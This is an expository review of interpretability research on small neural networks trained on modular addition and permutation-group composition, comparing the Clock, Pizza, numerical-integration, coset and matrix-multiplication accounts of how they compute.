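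At a coarse level, both procedures also follow the same three steps. They put the numbers on a circle, find something proportional to the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and compare it with each possible answer. They differ only in how they carry out the second step, so some later researchers count them as one algorithm.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues based their tests on two consequences of averaging. One is that if a network begins by adding the two input embeddings, the same small change to either has the same effect on the logits, whereas if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. (Raising x slightly changes the product xy in proportion to y, while raising y changes it in proportion to x.) They calculated how a small change to each input's embedding affects a logit, measured how closely the two effects agreed in direction,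 and averaged the results over a random sample of inputs and answers. This measure, called gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

The figure for Model B shows that it does not simply add its inputs. The figure for Model A is less informative, because its constant attention adds the two embeddings by design, and only a shortcut around the attention treats the second number differently. Zhong and colleagues use the measure to rule out the Clock and another measure to identify the Pizza.

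The other measure, "distance irrelevance", uses the length of the average, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In a Pizza network, the correct answer's logit should therefore vary with a − b. Distance irrelevance compares this logit's variation among pairs with the same difference to its overall variation. It is near 0 if the difference accounts for almost all of the variation and near 1 if it accounts for almost none. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

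They then reduced the embedding to a single circle and ran the network on that. Using only its main circle, Model A was 32.8% accurate overall, and its accuracy was zero for pairs at certain distances. One would expect this if the model relies on the average of the two numbers' positions, which is close to zero when they are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Like Evans's speakers, who differ in what they lose when injured, the two models can be told apart by damaging them, even though they ordinarily perform the same.

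With one circle isolated, the researchers could also compare all of Model A's logits with the two formulas. On each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. Researchers should expect a Clock figure in that range even when the Clock description is wrong about the steps, because the formulas share most of their content and a perfect Pizza would fit the Clock formula at about 80%.

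Most of these tests use logits, which alone can't prove what happened earlier in the network. In principle, a network could multiply its inputs and then scale the result by the Pizza's factor. Zhong and colleagues give two reasons to think that Model A doesn't do this. First, they prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the two inputs' cosines and sines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so a network that starts by adding would naturally produce it. Second, they examined the weights of a related network that adds the embeddings outright. In that network, 44 neurons served one circle, and their combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle of the summed vector.

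The circuits they found were more complicated than their textbook version of the Pizza, so they defined the procedure by its pattern of logits rather than by a particular circuit. "Pizza" therefore names a family of step-by-step descriptions that all begin by taking an average.

The evidence for the Clock in Model B is less complete. The Clock formula predicts that the correct answer gets the same logit for every pair. When the researchers isolated one circle, Model B's logit for the correct answer did not depend on a − b, but it did depend on a + b. They conjecture that Model B adds the angles almost perfectly and that removing most of the embedding impairs only the final scoring.

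By a rough comparison with the 80% figure, the network of Nanda and colleagues doesn't seem to run a plain Pizza, even at the three frequencies where its attention heads pass on only a sum. If it did, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) should have accounted for only about 80% of the variance in the combinations read from the neurons at those frequencies, but they accounted for at least 93%. What the ReLU layer does there therefore needs a separate explanation.

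### Which networks use which

To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly used the Pizza, and those with more mostly used the Clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. They attribute this to extra width helping the layers of neurons more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

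A network's design doesn't fully determine which procedure it learns, though. After several tries, the researchers obtained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. That network could have used attention to multiply its inputs but apparently didn't. In another run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared. The researchers also think that a single network can run a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

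Many of their networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed their strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the paper leaves their methods for later study. This seems to conflict with the finding of Nanda and colleagues that all their generalising networks trained with weight decay used variations of one method. But the two groups used different values of p, amounts of training data and penalties on large weights, so both may be right about their own networks. A network's success at modular addition is therefore not enough to show that the circular explanation applies to it.

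### How several circles repair the failures

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on Model A's circles, but some come close. One of its main circles has frequency 17, where numbers 26 apart are almost opposite. For 45 + 19 = 5 (mod 59), the average of the two points on that circle has a length of only 0.03.

The other two main circles, with frequencies 3 and 44, arrange the same numbers differently. On them, the averages of 45 and 19 have lengths of about 0.53 and 0.34, respectively. All three circles score 5 highest, and with equal weights its total is 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the next-highest answers. A Clock network adds up several circles too, but only to widen a narrow lead, because each of its circles handles every pair. A Pizza network also needs several circles because each one fails on some pairs that others can handle.

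Extra circles of the ordinary kind wouldn't help with 9 + 3 on a 12-hour clock. If each hour takes up an odd multiple of 30°, 9 and 3 are still opposite. If it takes up an even multiple, they are no longer opposite, but 12 and 6 share a position, so the circle doesn't distinguish the answer, 12, from 6.

Zhong and colleagues found a different kind of helper in Model A, which they call an accompanying pizza. It averages the two numbers' positions on a circle with twice the original angle per hour, and skips the doubling. It then reverses the direction of the average and compares the result with the answers' positions on the original circle. At 60° per hour, 9 and 3 both land at 180°, so their average has full length, and reversing it gives 0°, which is 12 o'clock on the original circle. The helper is wrong for numbers that are close together (it gives 7 for 6 + 7), so it is useful only as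 a supplement to the main circle.

All three of Model A's main circles had such a companion, and when a companion was isolated, the matching formula accounted for over 97% of the variance in the logits. Although the companions are visible in the embedding and the formula describes them accurately, the trained network barely depended on them. Its accuracy was still 99.7% without the companions, and 16.7% with only the companions. The researchers conjecture that the companions form early in training to make up for the blind spots, and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

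### Whether the network grasped a principle

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. As a summary of why the answers are right, this covers both Clock and Pizza networks, but it does not describe the operations that Pizza networks perform.

The difference matters to an argument about whether neural networks understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds. The most demanding is "principled understanding", which a model has when it stops relying on memorised cases and implements a procedure that gives the correct output for a whole class of inputs. Their main example is the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues.

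Beckmann and Queloz point out that the network first memorised the training pairs and later replaced that store with a compact circuit that answers new pairs. By treating addition as rotation, the network also reduced a two-part rule (add, then take the remainder) to a single operation, since a rotation past the full circle wraps around by itself. They then argue that the circuit meets the conditions philosophers place on explanatory understanding. It brings many separate facts under one principle and compresses them, it is consistent and simple, and it supports correct conclusions about new cases. They argue that it also meets the requirement that understanding must rest on truths, because the trigonometric identities are true.

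They qualify their claims, saying that the circuit meets the conditions "functionally", that the understanding is fixed once training ends, and that large language models mix such circuits with memorisation and shallow rules of thumb.

They don't discuss the Pizza, but most of their case would apply to Model A, which also answers unseen pairs correctly and uses a few circles instead of a table. By their definition, which requires a general procedure with correct outputs, Model A has principled understanding too. But the role they give the angle-addition identities doesn't carry over. Model A relies instead on the fact that the average of two points on a circle lies at half their summed angle or opposite it. The angle-addition identities are true whichever network is running, so their truth can't be a reason to think that a particular network relies on them.

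Beckmann and Queloz write that the network can encode the required multiplications directly in the weights of its layer of neurons, which shows how easily the identities can be mistaken for a description of the mechanism. A weight multiplies an input by a fixed number, but the identities require multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), and both of those change with the input. Attention can perform that kind of multiplication, but a ReLU layer has to get the same result another way, which is why a network without variable attention ends up with a different procedure.

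At a coarse grain, both networks do seem to add numbers on a clock by combining rotations, and the evidence about circles and logits supports this. A defender could say that this idea, rather than the identities, was always the principle. But combining rotations works for every pair of numbers, while each of Model A's circles nearly fails for some pairs, which the network gets right only because other circles compensate. Beckmann and Queloz warn that we can't tell from a language model's broad success whether one unifying mechanism or many shallow ones produced it. The same caution applies to their own example, where both networks can answer every question correctly but only one has a circle that works for all pairs.

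## Modular addition: what the neurons do inside the layer left unexplained

In a Pizza network, the ReLU layer receives the average of two points on a circle and has to double the angle of that average. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves this layer, but had checked the step between by running every possible input through it. A complete list of inputs and outputs is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the neurons double the angle.

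Yip and colleagues also criticise an analysis by Andrey Gromov, who gave a formula for networks whose neurons square their inputs. Gromov's evidence was that each neuron's weights had roughly one frequency. Yip and colleagues think this is too little to show that trained networks follow the formula, and they set out to explain the ReLU layer from its weights. Their networks were one-layer transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 ReLU neurons, and answered every pair correctly. The network they studied most closely used circles of frequency 12, 18, 21 and 22.

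### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

Most neurons in this network fall into four groups, one for each circle. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 96% of the variation in the neuron's summed input, and a single frequency accounted for over 98% of the variation in its weights to the logits. The two frequencies were almost always the same.

Within a group, each neuron has its own phase φ, a fixed angle that comes from its weights. Its summed input is proportional to

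cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where w is again the angle between neighbouring numbers. The first factor is the length of the average, with a minus sign if the average points the opposite way from w(a + b)/2. The neuron's weight to each answer c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ), with an output phase ψ. Yip and colleagues found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ. At frequency 12, a straight line relating the two phases had an R² above 0.99, meaning that it accounted for over 99% of their variation.

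On a 12-hour clock, the angles for 10 and 3 average to 15°. A neuron with a phase of −15° responds most strongly to that direction, and its outgoing weights favour the answer at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The doubling therefore comes from how a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are matched, and no neuron doubles an angle by itself.

But other neurons respond to the same average and favour other answers. Their contributions cancel in the right way because the phases lie all around the circle. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, or about 3°. The gaps were only loosely even, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians, nearly as large as their average.

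Leaving aside the length of the average, a group's score for answer c is a sum with one term per neuron:

width × ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The width is the neuron's share of the circle, which depends on the size of its weights. Each term is the area of a thin rectangle, so with many neurons the sum approximates the area under a smooth curve. That area, an integral over a full turn of φ, equals (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c)). Multiplying it by the length of the average gives the Pizza's logit.

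The sum is easy to work out when a + b and c are both 0 and the neurons are evenly spaced. A full turn is 6.283 radians, so four neurons have a width of 1.571 each. Only the neuron at 0° has a positive input, so the total is 1.571 × 1 × 1 = 1.571. With eight neurons, the two at ±45° also have positive inputs, but cos(2φ) is zero there, so the total is the width of one neuron, 0.785. With sixteen, the neurons at ±22.5° add to the total and those at ±67.5° subtract from it, which gives 0.693, compared with 0.667 for the integral.

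These totals assume that one neuron's phase lines up exactly with the direction of the average. For other sums, the average may point midway between the phases of two neurons.

| Evenly spaced neurons | Score of the correct answer, average lined up with a neuron | Score of the correct answer, average midway between two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.571 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.785 | 0.601 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
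| Integral | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With four neurons, every answer would score zero for some sums, but with sixteen, the score hardly depends on the direction of the average. The trained network has over a hundred neurons per circle on average, but their spacing is less regular.

### The sum and the integral

Yip and colleagues conclude that the network performs numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. In their account, the step description is the weighted sum of ReLUs, together with the facts about frequencies and phases that fix its weights. The integral belongs to the why-explanation, because the network just adds up 512 terms, one for each neuron, and we need the integral only to see why the total is close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)).

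A network that adds up rectangles does seem to be integrating numerically, since numerical integration consists of nothing else. But the phrase "numerical integration" then describes what the sum approximates, without adding a further operation.

In an appendix, Yip and colleagues show that the why-explanation also works if another rule with certain symmetries replaces ReLU. The score is still a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), and the correct answer still scores highest if that multiple is positive. For neurons that square their inputs, for example, the 2/3 becomes π/2. Someone who knew only that the sum approximates such an integral couldn't tell whether the neurons squared their inputs or set negative ones to zero.

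The account does explain how this layer can produce cos(w(a + b)) without multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb). Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and applies ReLU, and the next layer of weights adds up the results.

### A guarantee computed from the weights

To test how much of the layer they had explained, Yip and colleagues used compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues had proposed in 2024. A compact proof uses a network's weights and an explanation of how it works to guarantee a level of accuracy, with less computation than trying every input. Gross and colleagues had tested the idea on transformers trained to output the largest of k whole numbers. Those transformers had attention but no layers of neurons, so the ReLU layer was a harder case.

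The reasoning is that a good explanation should save computation. With p = 59 there are 3,481 possible pairs, and the layer has 512 neurons that each read and write 128 numbers. Running every pair through the layer takes on the order of 228 million operations, while reading each weight and each input once would take about 69,000. A proof that uses so few operations has to rely on some regularity in the weights, because it can't run every pair through the layer.

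Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 + x/2. The second term is linear and easy to handle separately, so they derived their guarantee for the absolute value. The curve never rises or falls by more than 2 units per radian of phase, which limits how far each rectangle can depart from it, given its neuron's phase and width. The limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs. They then added an allowance for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly double the input phase.

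The researchers could guarantee that the error was at most 70%, 49%, 54% and 48% of the integral's average size at the four frequencies. A limit of 100% would be worthless, because always predicting zero would do as well. When they tried every input, the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The guarantee is loose mainly because it ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, which the researchers didn't know how to calculate efficiently. They take this as a sign that they don't completely understand the network's integration.

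This is a different kind of evidence from a good fit to the logits. If the output phases had no relation to the input phases, the allowance for the mismatch would have made the guarantee useless, however accurate the network was. But the guarantee covers only the main contribution of one layer. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the logits that neglects no terms as future work, so they do not yet have a low-compute proof that the network answers correctly.

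They also trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron they considered, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Among the 100, the phase-doubling rule held well (R² above 0.9) on every circle in 78 networks, but only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases. The measured errors were below 0.1 on 82% of the 358 circles in those 100 networks.

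Yip and colleagues say that numerical integration appears in most trained models. The figures support this for individual circles, but they come from the 100 networks that had already passed the first check. The remaining third may work much the same way with a few irregular neurons, or may need another explanation.

### How a Pizza network can have Clock logits

The integral accounts for the Pizza network's logits, but the Clock formula fits them better than the Pizza formula does, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Someone who looked only at the logits would conclude that the network ran a Clock, although its constant attention can't multiply the two inputs, as a Clock must.

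When the researchers kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, the figures reversed, to 0.99 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock. The difference comes from the linear half and from a second, weaker frequency in each neuron's input, which is nearly always twice the main one. The input phase at this secondary frequency is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. The main wave cancels out of the linear half when the neurons are added up, but the secondary wave survives and contributes a multiple of

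−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the formula for the accompanying pizza that Zhong and colleagues found in Model A, which compensates for the main circle's failures when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. It reduces the correct answer's lead when the numbers are close together, but the main circle is strong enough there to keep the correct answer ahead.

If the companion is a third as strong as the main circle, the factor that multiplies cos(w(a + b − c)) varies between 0.33 and 0.71 instead of between 0 and 1. The logits then depend less on a − b, which makes them more like the Clock's. On a single circle with this mixture, the Clock formula would fit at about 98% and the Pizza formula at about 89%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured for the whole network.

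This weakens any argument that infers Clock-like steps from Clock-like outputs. It also suggests that the original network of Nanda and colleagues may use a Pizza with companions at the frequencies where the ReLU layer seemed to receive only a sum, since that could match the Clock as closely as the layer's output did. The results of Yip and colleagues don't show whether it does, because they trained their own networks with a different p and a different form of attention.

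### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues looked for a description coarse enough to cover every network, instead of dividing the computation more finely. They model the description on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

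To add 55 and 46 modulo 91, for example, one can use just their remainders modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the remainders are 6 and 4, which sum to 3. Modulo 13, they are 3 and 7, which sum to 10. The numbers below 91 with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, and 55 + 46 = 101 is indeed 10 modulo 91. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

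This doesn't work for a prime like 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On Model A's circle of frequency 44, which is equivalent to frequency 15 in the opposite direction, numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours, because 4 × 15 is 60, one step more than a complete turn of 59. A neuron that responds strongly to 0 therefore also responds to 4, 8, 55 and 51. These numbers resemble a coset, but no exact rule about remainders defines the set.

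On this account, a network uses a handful of frequencies, and the neurons for each frequency raise the scores of an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Adding these contributions across several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others, as in the Clock.

The main assumption is that each neuron in the first layer is a "simple neuron". Its input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency, and its outgoing weights form a wave whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. If the two input phases are equal, the output phase is double the input phase, which is the rule Yip and colleagues found, so the two accounts of the neurons are consistent.

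McCracken and colleagues tested the assumption on networks with one to four layers by replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the range of training settings. In transformers, the fits for neurons after the first layer also needed terms in a + b. The experiment is good evidence for the description of the first layer because it involved intervening on the neurons.

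Their theorem that simple neurons respond to approximate cosets adds less. A simple neuron is made of cosines, and the numbers where a cosine is positive always lie together on its circle. For example, a cosine of frequency 15 centred on 0 is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers. The authors acknowledge in their proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, which they say is why the proof is so simple. Most of the content is therefore in the claim that the neurons are simple.

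They also argue that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n, like the number of factors in the Chinese remainder theorem. They estimate that with about ln n random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than 15% of its own score. That means five frequencies for n = 59 and n = 113, close to the handful that researchers have found. In their experiments, too, the number of frequencies rose roughly logarithmically over moduli from 3 to nearly 5,000.

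They call the derivation heuristic, and it uses an approximation that they admit is bad for answers far from the correct one. It also assumes that every circle contributes equally, as in the Clock. In a Pizza network the strengths change with a − b, so the derivation leaves out the feature that distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock.

The evidence that networks do something like the Chinese remainder theorem, rather than just add up waves, is mixed. With n = 66, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues count as strong evidence for their account. With n = 91, which is also not prime, they found no such preference across 100,000 runs of a network without attention. They count this too as evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not n is prime. Both findings can be true, but they do little to support the account if it is compatible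 with either result.

Even so, the coarse description helps explain the networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained because their numbers lay on lines or looping curves instead of circles. McCracken and colleagues found that such curves appear when the two axes of a plot come from circles of different frequencies. The circles are still there, but the plot mixes them. They show this for one network with n = 91 and claim that the same mixing accounts for all the non-circular cases.

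This is consistent with the distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a graph-search method that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute its features. Their description covers how a network combines clues from several circles, but not the smaller steps by which it finds the sum on each circle.

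### Whether the Clock occurs at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They argue that networks with constant and with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock, while possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice". This does contradict Zhong and colleagues, because it concerns what the ReLU layer receives.

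If attention had already multiplied the inputs, as in the Clock, each pair would reach the ReLU layer as a point on a circle, whereas the points would fill a disc if attention had only averaged them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model B, the standard example of a Clock, and examined its frequency-21 neurons. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc that looked almost identical to Model A's. Model B's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

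This is the most direct evidence so far about the second step in Model B, and it counts against the Clock as an account of that step. It also fits Yip and colleagues' finding that Clock-like logits can come from a layer that starts with an average.

The general argument is weaker because its assumptions already exclude multiplying the inputs, which a Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that simple neurons produce a disc when their phases for the two inputs are equal, and a torus when the phases are independent. A torus is a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the positions of both numbers. But a simple neuron, by definition, adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so whether the Clock occurs depends on how many neurons are simple. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term in a + b, which they attribute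 to attention acting as a weak non-linearity. This suggests some multiplication, though much less than in a full Clock.

They also compared hundreds of trained networks by recording which pair (a, b) made each neuron respond most. The results for constant and ordinary attention were very similar, with most neurons responding most when the two numbers were close. But in their tables they label the difference between the two designs "extremely strong" on gradient symmetricity, which compares how the two inputs affect the logits. Yet they conclude that the designs are very close on every measure. They also conclude from these scores that neither design performs vector addition, although their main argument is that both produce the vector-addition disc. The networks may well share a first step and differ in later ones, but then anyone who says they use "the same algorithm" needs to state the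 level of detail at which it is the same.

An appendix offers the hypothesis that all the networks approximate the same map, which takes two positions on a circle to the position of their sum, and that they do so "via different intermediate representations". Any network that correctly adds numbers on circles, including a perfect Clock, will approximate that map. The map therefore describes what the networks compute on each circle, but a description of their steps would have to record the different intermediate representations.

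Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, still describe the Clock and the Pizza as distinct procedures that arise under different training conditions. They also cite the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as a unifying view.

The main remaining evidence for a real Clock comes from the original network of Nanda and colleagues, where two attention heads each seemed to multiply the inputs at one frequency. That network may differ from those of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who used a smaller p and trained on 90% of the pairs instead of 30%. Examining the inputs to the original network's ReLU layer at those two frequencies would show whether they form a circle or a disc.

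## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same networks

Three teams have studied small networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Unlike in modular addition, the order of the inputs usually affects the result. The networks have essentially the same design and learn the same task, but each team published a different explanation of how they do it. The design is simpler than that of the modular addition transformers because it has no attention, so a single ReLU layer combines the two inputs.

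### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 sends each number to one of the three, and no two to the same one. Suppose P swaps 1 and 2, and Q swaps 2 and 3. Applying P and then Q sends 1 to 3 (P sends 1 to 2, and Q sends 2 to 3), 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. Applying Q and then P sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, which is a different permutation.

The 120 permutations of five numbers form a group called S5. Roughly, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which one member (the identity) changes nothing and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p.

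The permutations in S5 that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them still leaves 1 in place. If we sort all 120 permutations by where they send 1, we get the five cosets of this subgroup, each with 24 permutations. We can also sort the permutations by which number they send to 5, which gives the cosets of the subgroup that leaves 5 in place. The two sortings have exactly one set in common, the permutations that send 1 to 5.

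A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For a permutation, we can put a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends i to j, and 0 everywhere else. P then has the rows 010, 100 and 001, and Q has the rows 100, 001 and 010. The product PQ has the rows 001, 100 and 010, which sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, just as P followed by Q does. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For these matrices, it equals how many numbers the permutation leaves in place, so the identity has the highest trace.

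The 5 × 5 matrices for S5 are slightly redundant, because rearranging five numbers never changes their total. Removing the redundancy leaves 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. Their traces are lower by one. The standard representation is one of seven representations of S5 that are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones. Another is the sign, a single number that is +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. When two permutations are combined, their signs multiply.

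### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trains networks to combine two members of a group, mainly S5. The network receives the two permutations as bare symbols. In effect, each of its 128 neurons stores one number for each possible first permutation and another for each possible second permutation. The neuron adds the numbers for the two permutations it is given and applies ReLU to the sum. It also has an output weight for each of the 120 possible answers, so three lists of 120 numbers describe it completely. The network trained on 40% of the 14,400 ordered pairs and, after a long delay, learned to answer the rest.

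They proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each permutation, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer c by multiplying the product by the matrix of c's inverse and taking the trace. If c is correct, the inverse undoes the combination and leaves the identity matrix, which has the highest trace. This is a why-explanation for any network whose logits are these traces.

The proposal also covers the trigonometric account of modular addition. In that case, the matrices are rotations with entries cos(wa) and sin(wa). Multiplying two of them gives the angle-addition identities, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

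The evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. In the main S5 network, the standard representation and the sign explained almost all the variation in the numbers stored for the inputs. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. The neurons fell into clear groups, with 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign and two that never fired.

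To test the multiplication step, Chughtai and colleagues looked for the entries of the combined permutation's matrix in the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations that matched the standard representation's entries, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Removing the parts that matched the inputs' own matrices made no difference. As in modular addition, these results show that the answers depend on the combined quantity, but not that the network computed it by multiplying.

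They did work out the multiplication in full for the sign. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, four neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

For example, two even permutations give 2, and an even and an odd one give −2. The formula works because s and t can only be +1 or −1. For the 4 × 4 matrices, which this network relies on most, the researchers expected something similar but didn't identify the neurons that would carry it out.

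### Detecting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six numbers. They noticed that the 120 numbers a neuron stored for one input often took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could check every neuron against all of them. For most neurons, they found a subgroup for which the numbers were almost constant within each coset.

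Their worked example is a neuron for the coset of permutations that send 1 to 5. The number it stores for the first permutation depends only on where that permutation sends 1, and the number for the second depends only on which element that permutation sends to 5.

| Number in the middle | Stored value if the first permutation sends 1 to it | Stored value if the second permutation sends it to 5 |
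|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If the first permutation sends 1 to 4 and the second sends 4 to 5, their combination sends 1 to 5. The neuron adds −2 and 2 and gets zero. The sum is zero whenever the first permutation sends 1 to the same number that the second sends to 5. If the first sends 1 to 2 and the second sends 4 to 5, the combination sends 1 to a number other than 5, and the neuron adds 2 and 2 and fires with a value of 4.

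A single neuron of this kind misses many cases. If the first permutation sends 1 to 4 and the second sends 2 to 5, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero. Of the 25 combinations of rows, ten give a positive sum, ten give a negative one and five give zero. When the neuron fires, the combination does not send 1 to 5, but when it outputs zero, the combination may or may not. A second neuron with all its signs reversed fires in the ten cases where the first one's sum is negative.

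The neuron's output weights are lower for answers that send 1 to 5, so when it fires, it lowers their scores relative to the others. There are 25 possible statements of the form "i goes to j", and with neurons for all of them, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues also removed neurons to check that the networks rely on the ones that track cosets. Removing every neuron that didn't fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. With a much stricter threshold for fit, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered every pair correctly, although many other networks failed. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except with the sign representation.

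### How the same evidence supported both accounts

For the first permutation, the example neuron stores 4 times one entry of that permutation's matrix, plus 2 times the next entry, and so on along the first row. This is a weighted sum of matrix entries, which is what Chughtai and colleagues looked for in the weights. A network of such neurons would therefore pass their test without storing a complete matrix anywhere.

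Their evidence from the logits is also ambiguous. The trace used to score an answer c depends on how many numbers c and the correct answer send to the same place. Stander and colleagues describe this number as the count of cosets that the two permutations share. For the standard representation, the trace is that count minus one, so a logit that rises with the count also rises with the trace.

The evidence from inside the ReLU layer looks more specific, since Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the standard neurons' variation came from the matrices of the two inputs and how much came from the matrix of their combination. But one can calculate the same breakdown for the example neuron, weighting all 14,400 pairs equally.

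| Source of variation in a neuron's output | Measured in the main S5 network | Calculated for the example coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix of the first permutation | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Matrix of the second permutation | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Matrix of their combination | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Anything else | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The example neuron only adds two stored numbers and applies ReLU, but its output still varies with the matrix of the combination. The output is always 0 when the combination sends 1 to 5 and averages 2 otherwise, so it is correlated with the matrix entry that records whether 1 goes to 5. A coset neuron would therefore produce roughly the measured 11.3%. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the leftover 12.1% was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, but the example neuron has a similar remainder without multiplying anything.

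The two accounts still make different claims. The matrix account does not predict that a neuron should store the same number for every permutation in a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had seen clusters that matched cosets in a plot of the embeddings, but they were unsure whether the pattern meant anything.

The coset account also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. Adding 1 to all five values in the example's first list gives 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, which is still constant on cosets. But this list no longer averages to zero, so it mixes the standard representation with a constant, and neurons in the trained networks don't use such mixtures.

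Both teams had correctly described individual neurons. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the right answer. The matrix account doesn't explain the ReLU computation. The coset account requires certain sums to cancel but doesn't limit the other sums. For example, if a neuron stored 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4 for the first permutation, and the opposite values for the second, its sums would cancel in all the required cases. But it would hardly respond in many other cases, and a network with too many neurons like that couldn't rule out wrong answers.

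### Pairs of vectors

Wu and colleagues found a geometric connection between the two properties. The permutations of three numbers can be represented by 2 × 2 matrices that rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle, and each matrix permutes the three vectors that point to the triangle's corners. In networks trained on the permutations of four numbers, the researchers extracted the corners of a tetrahedron directly from the weights. In the standard representation of S5, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

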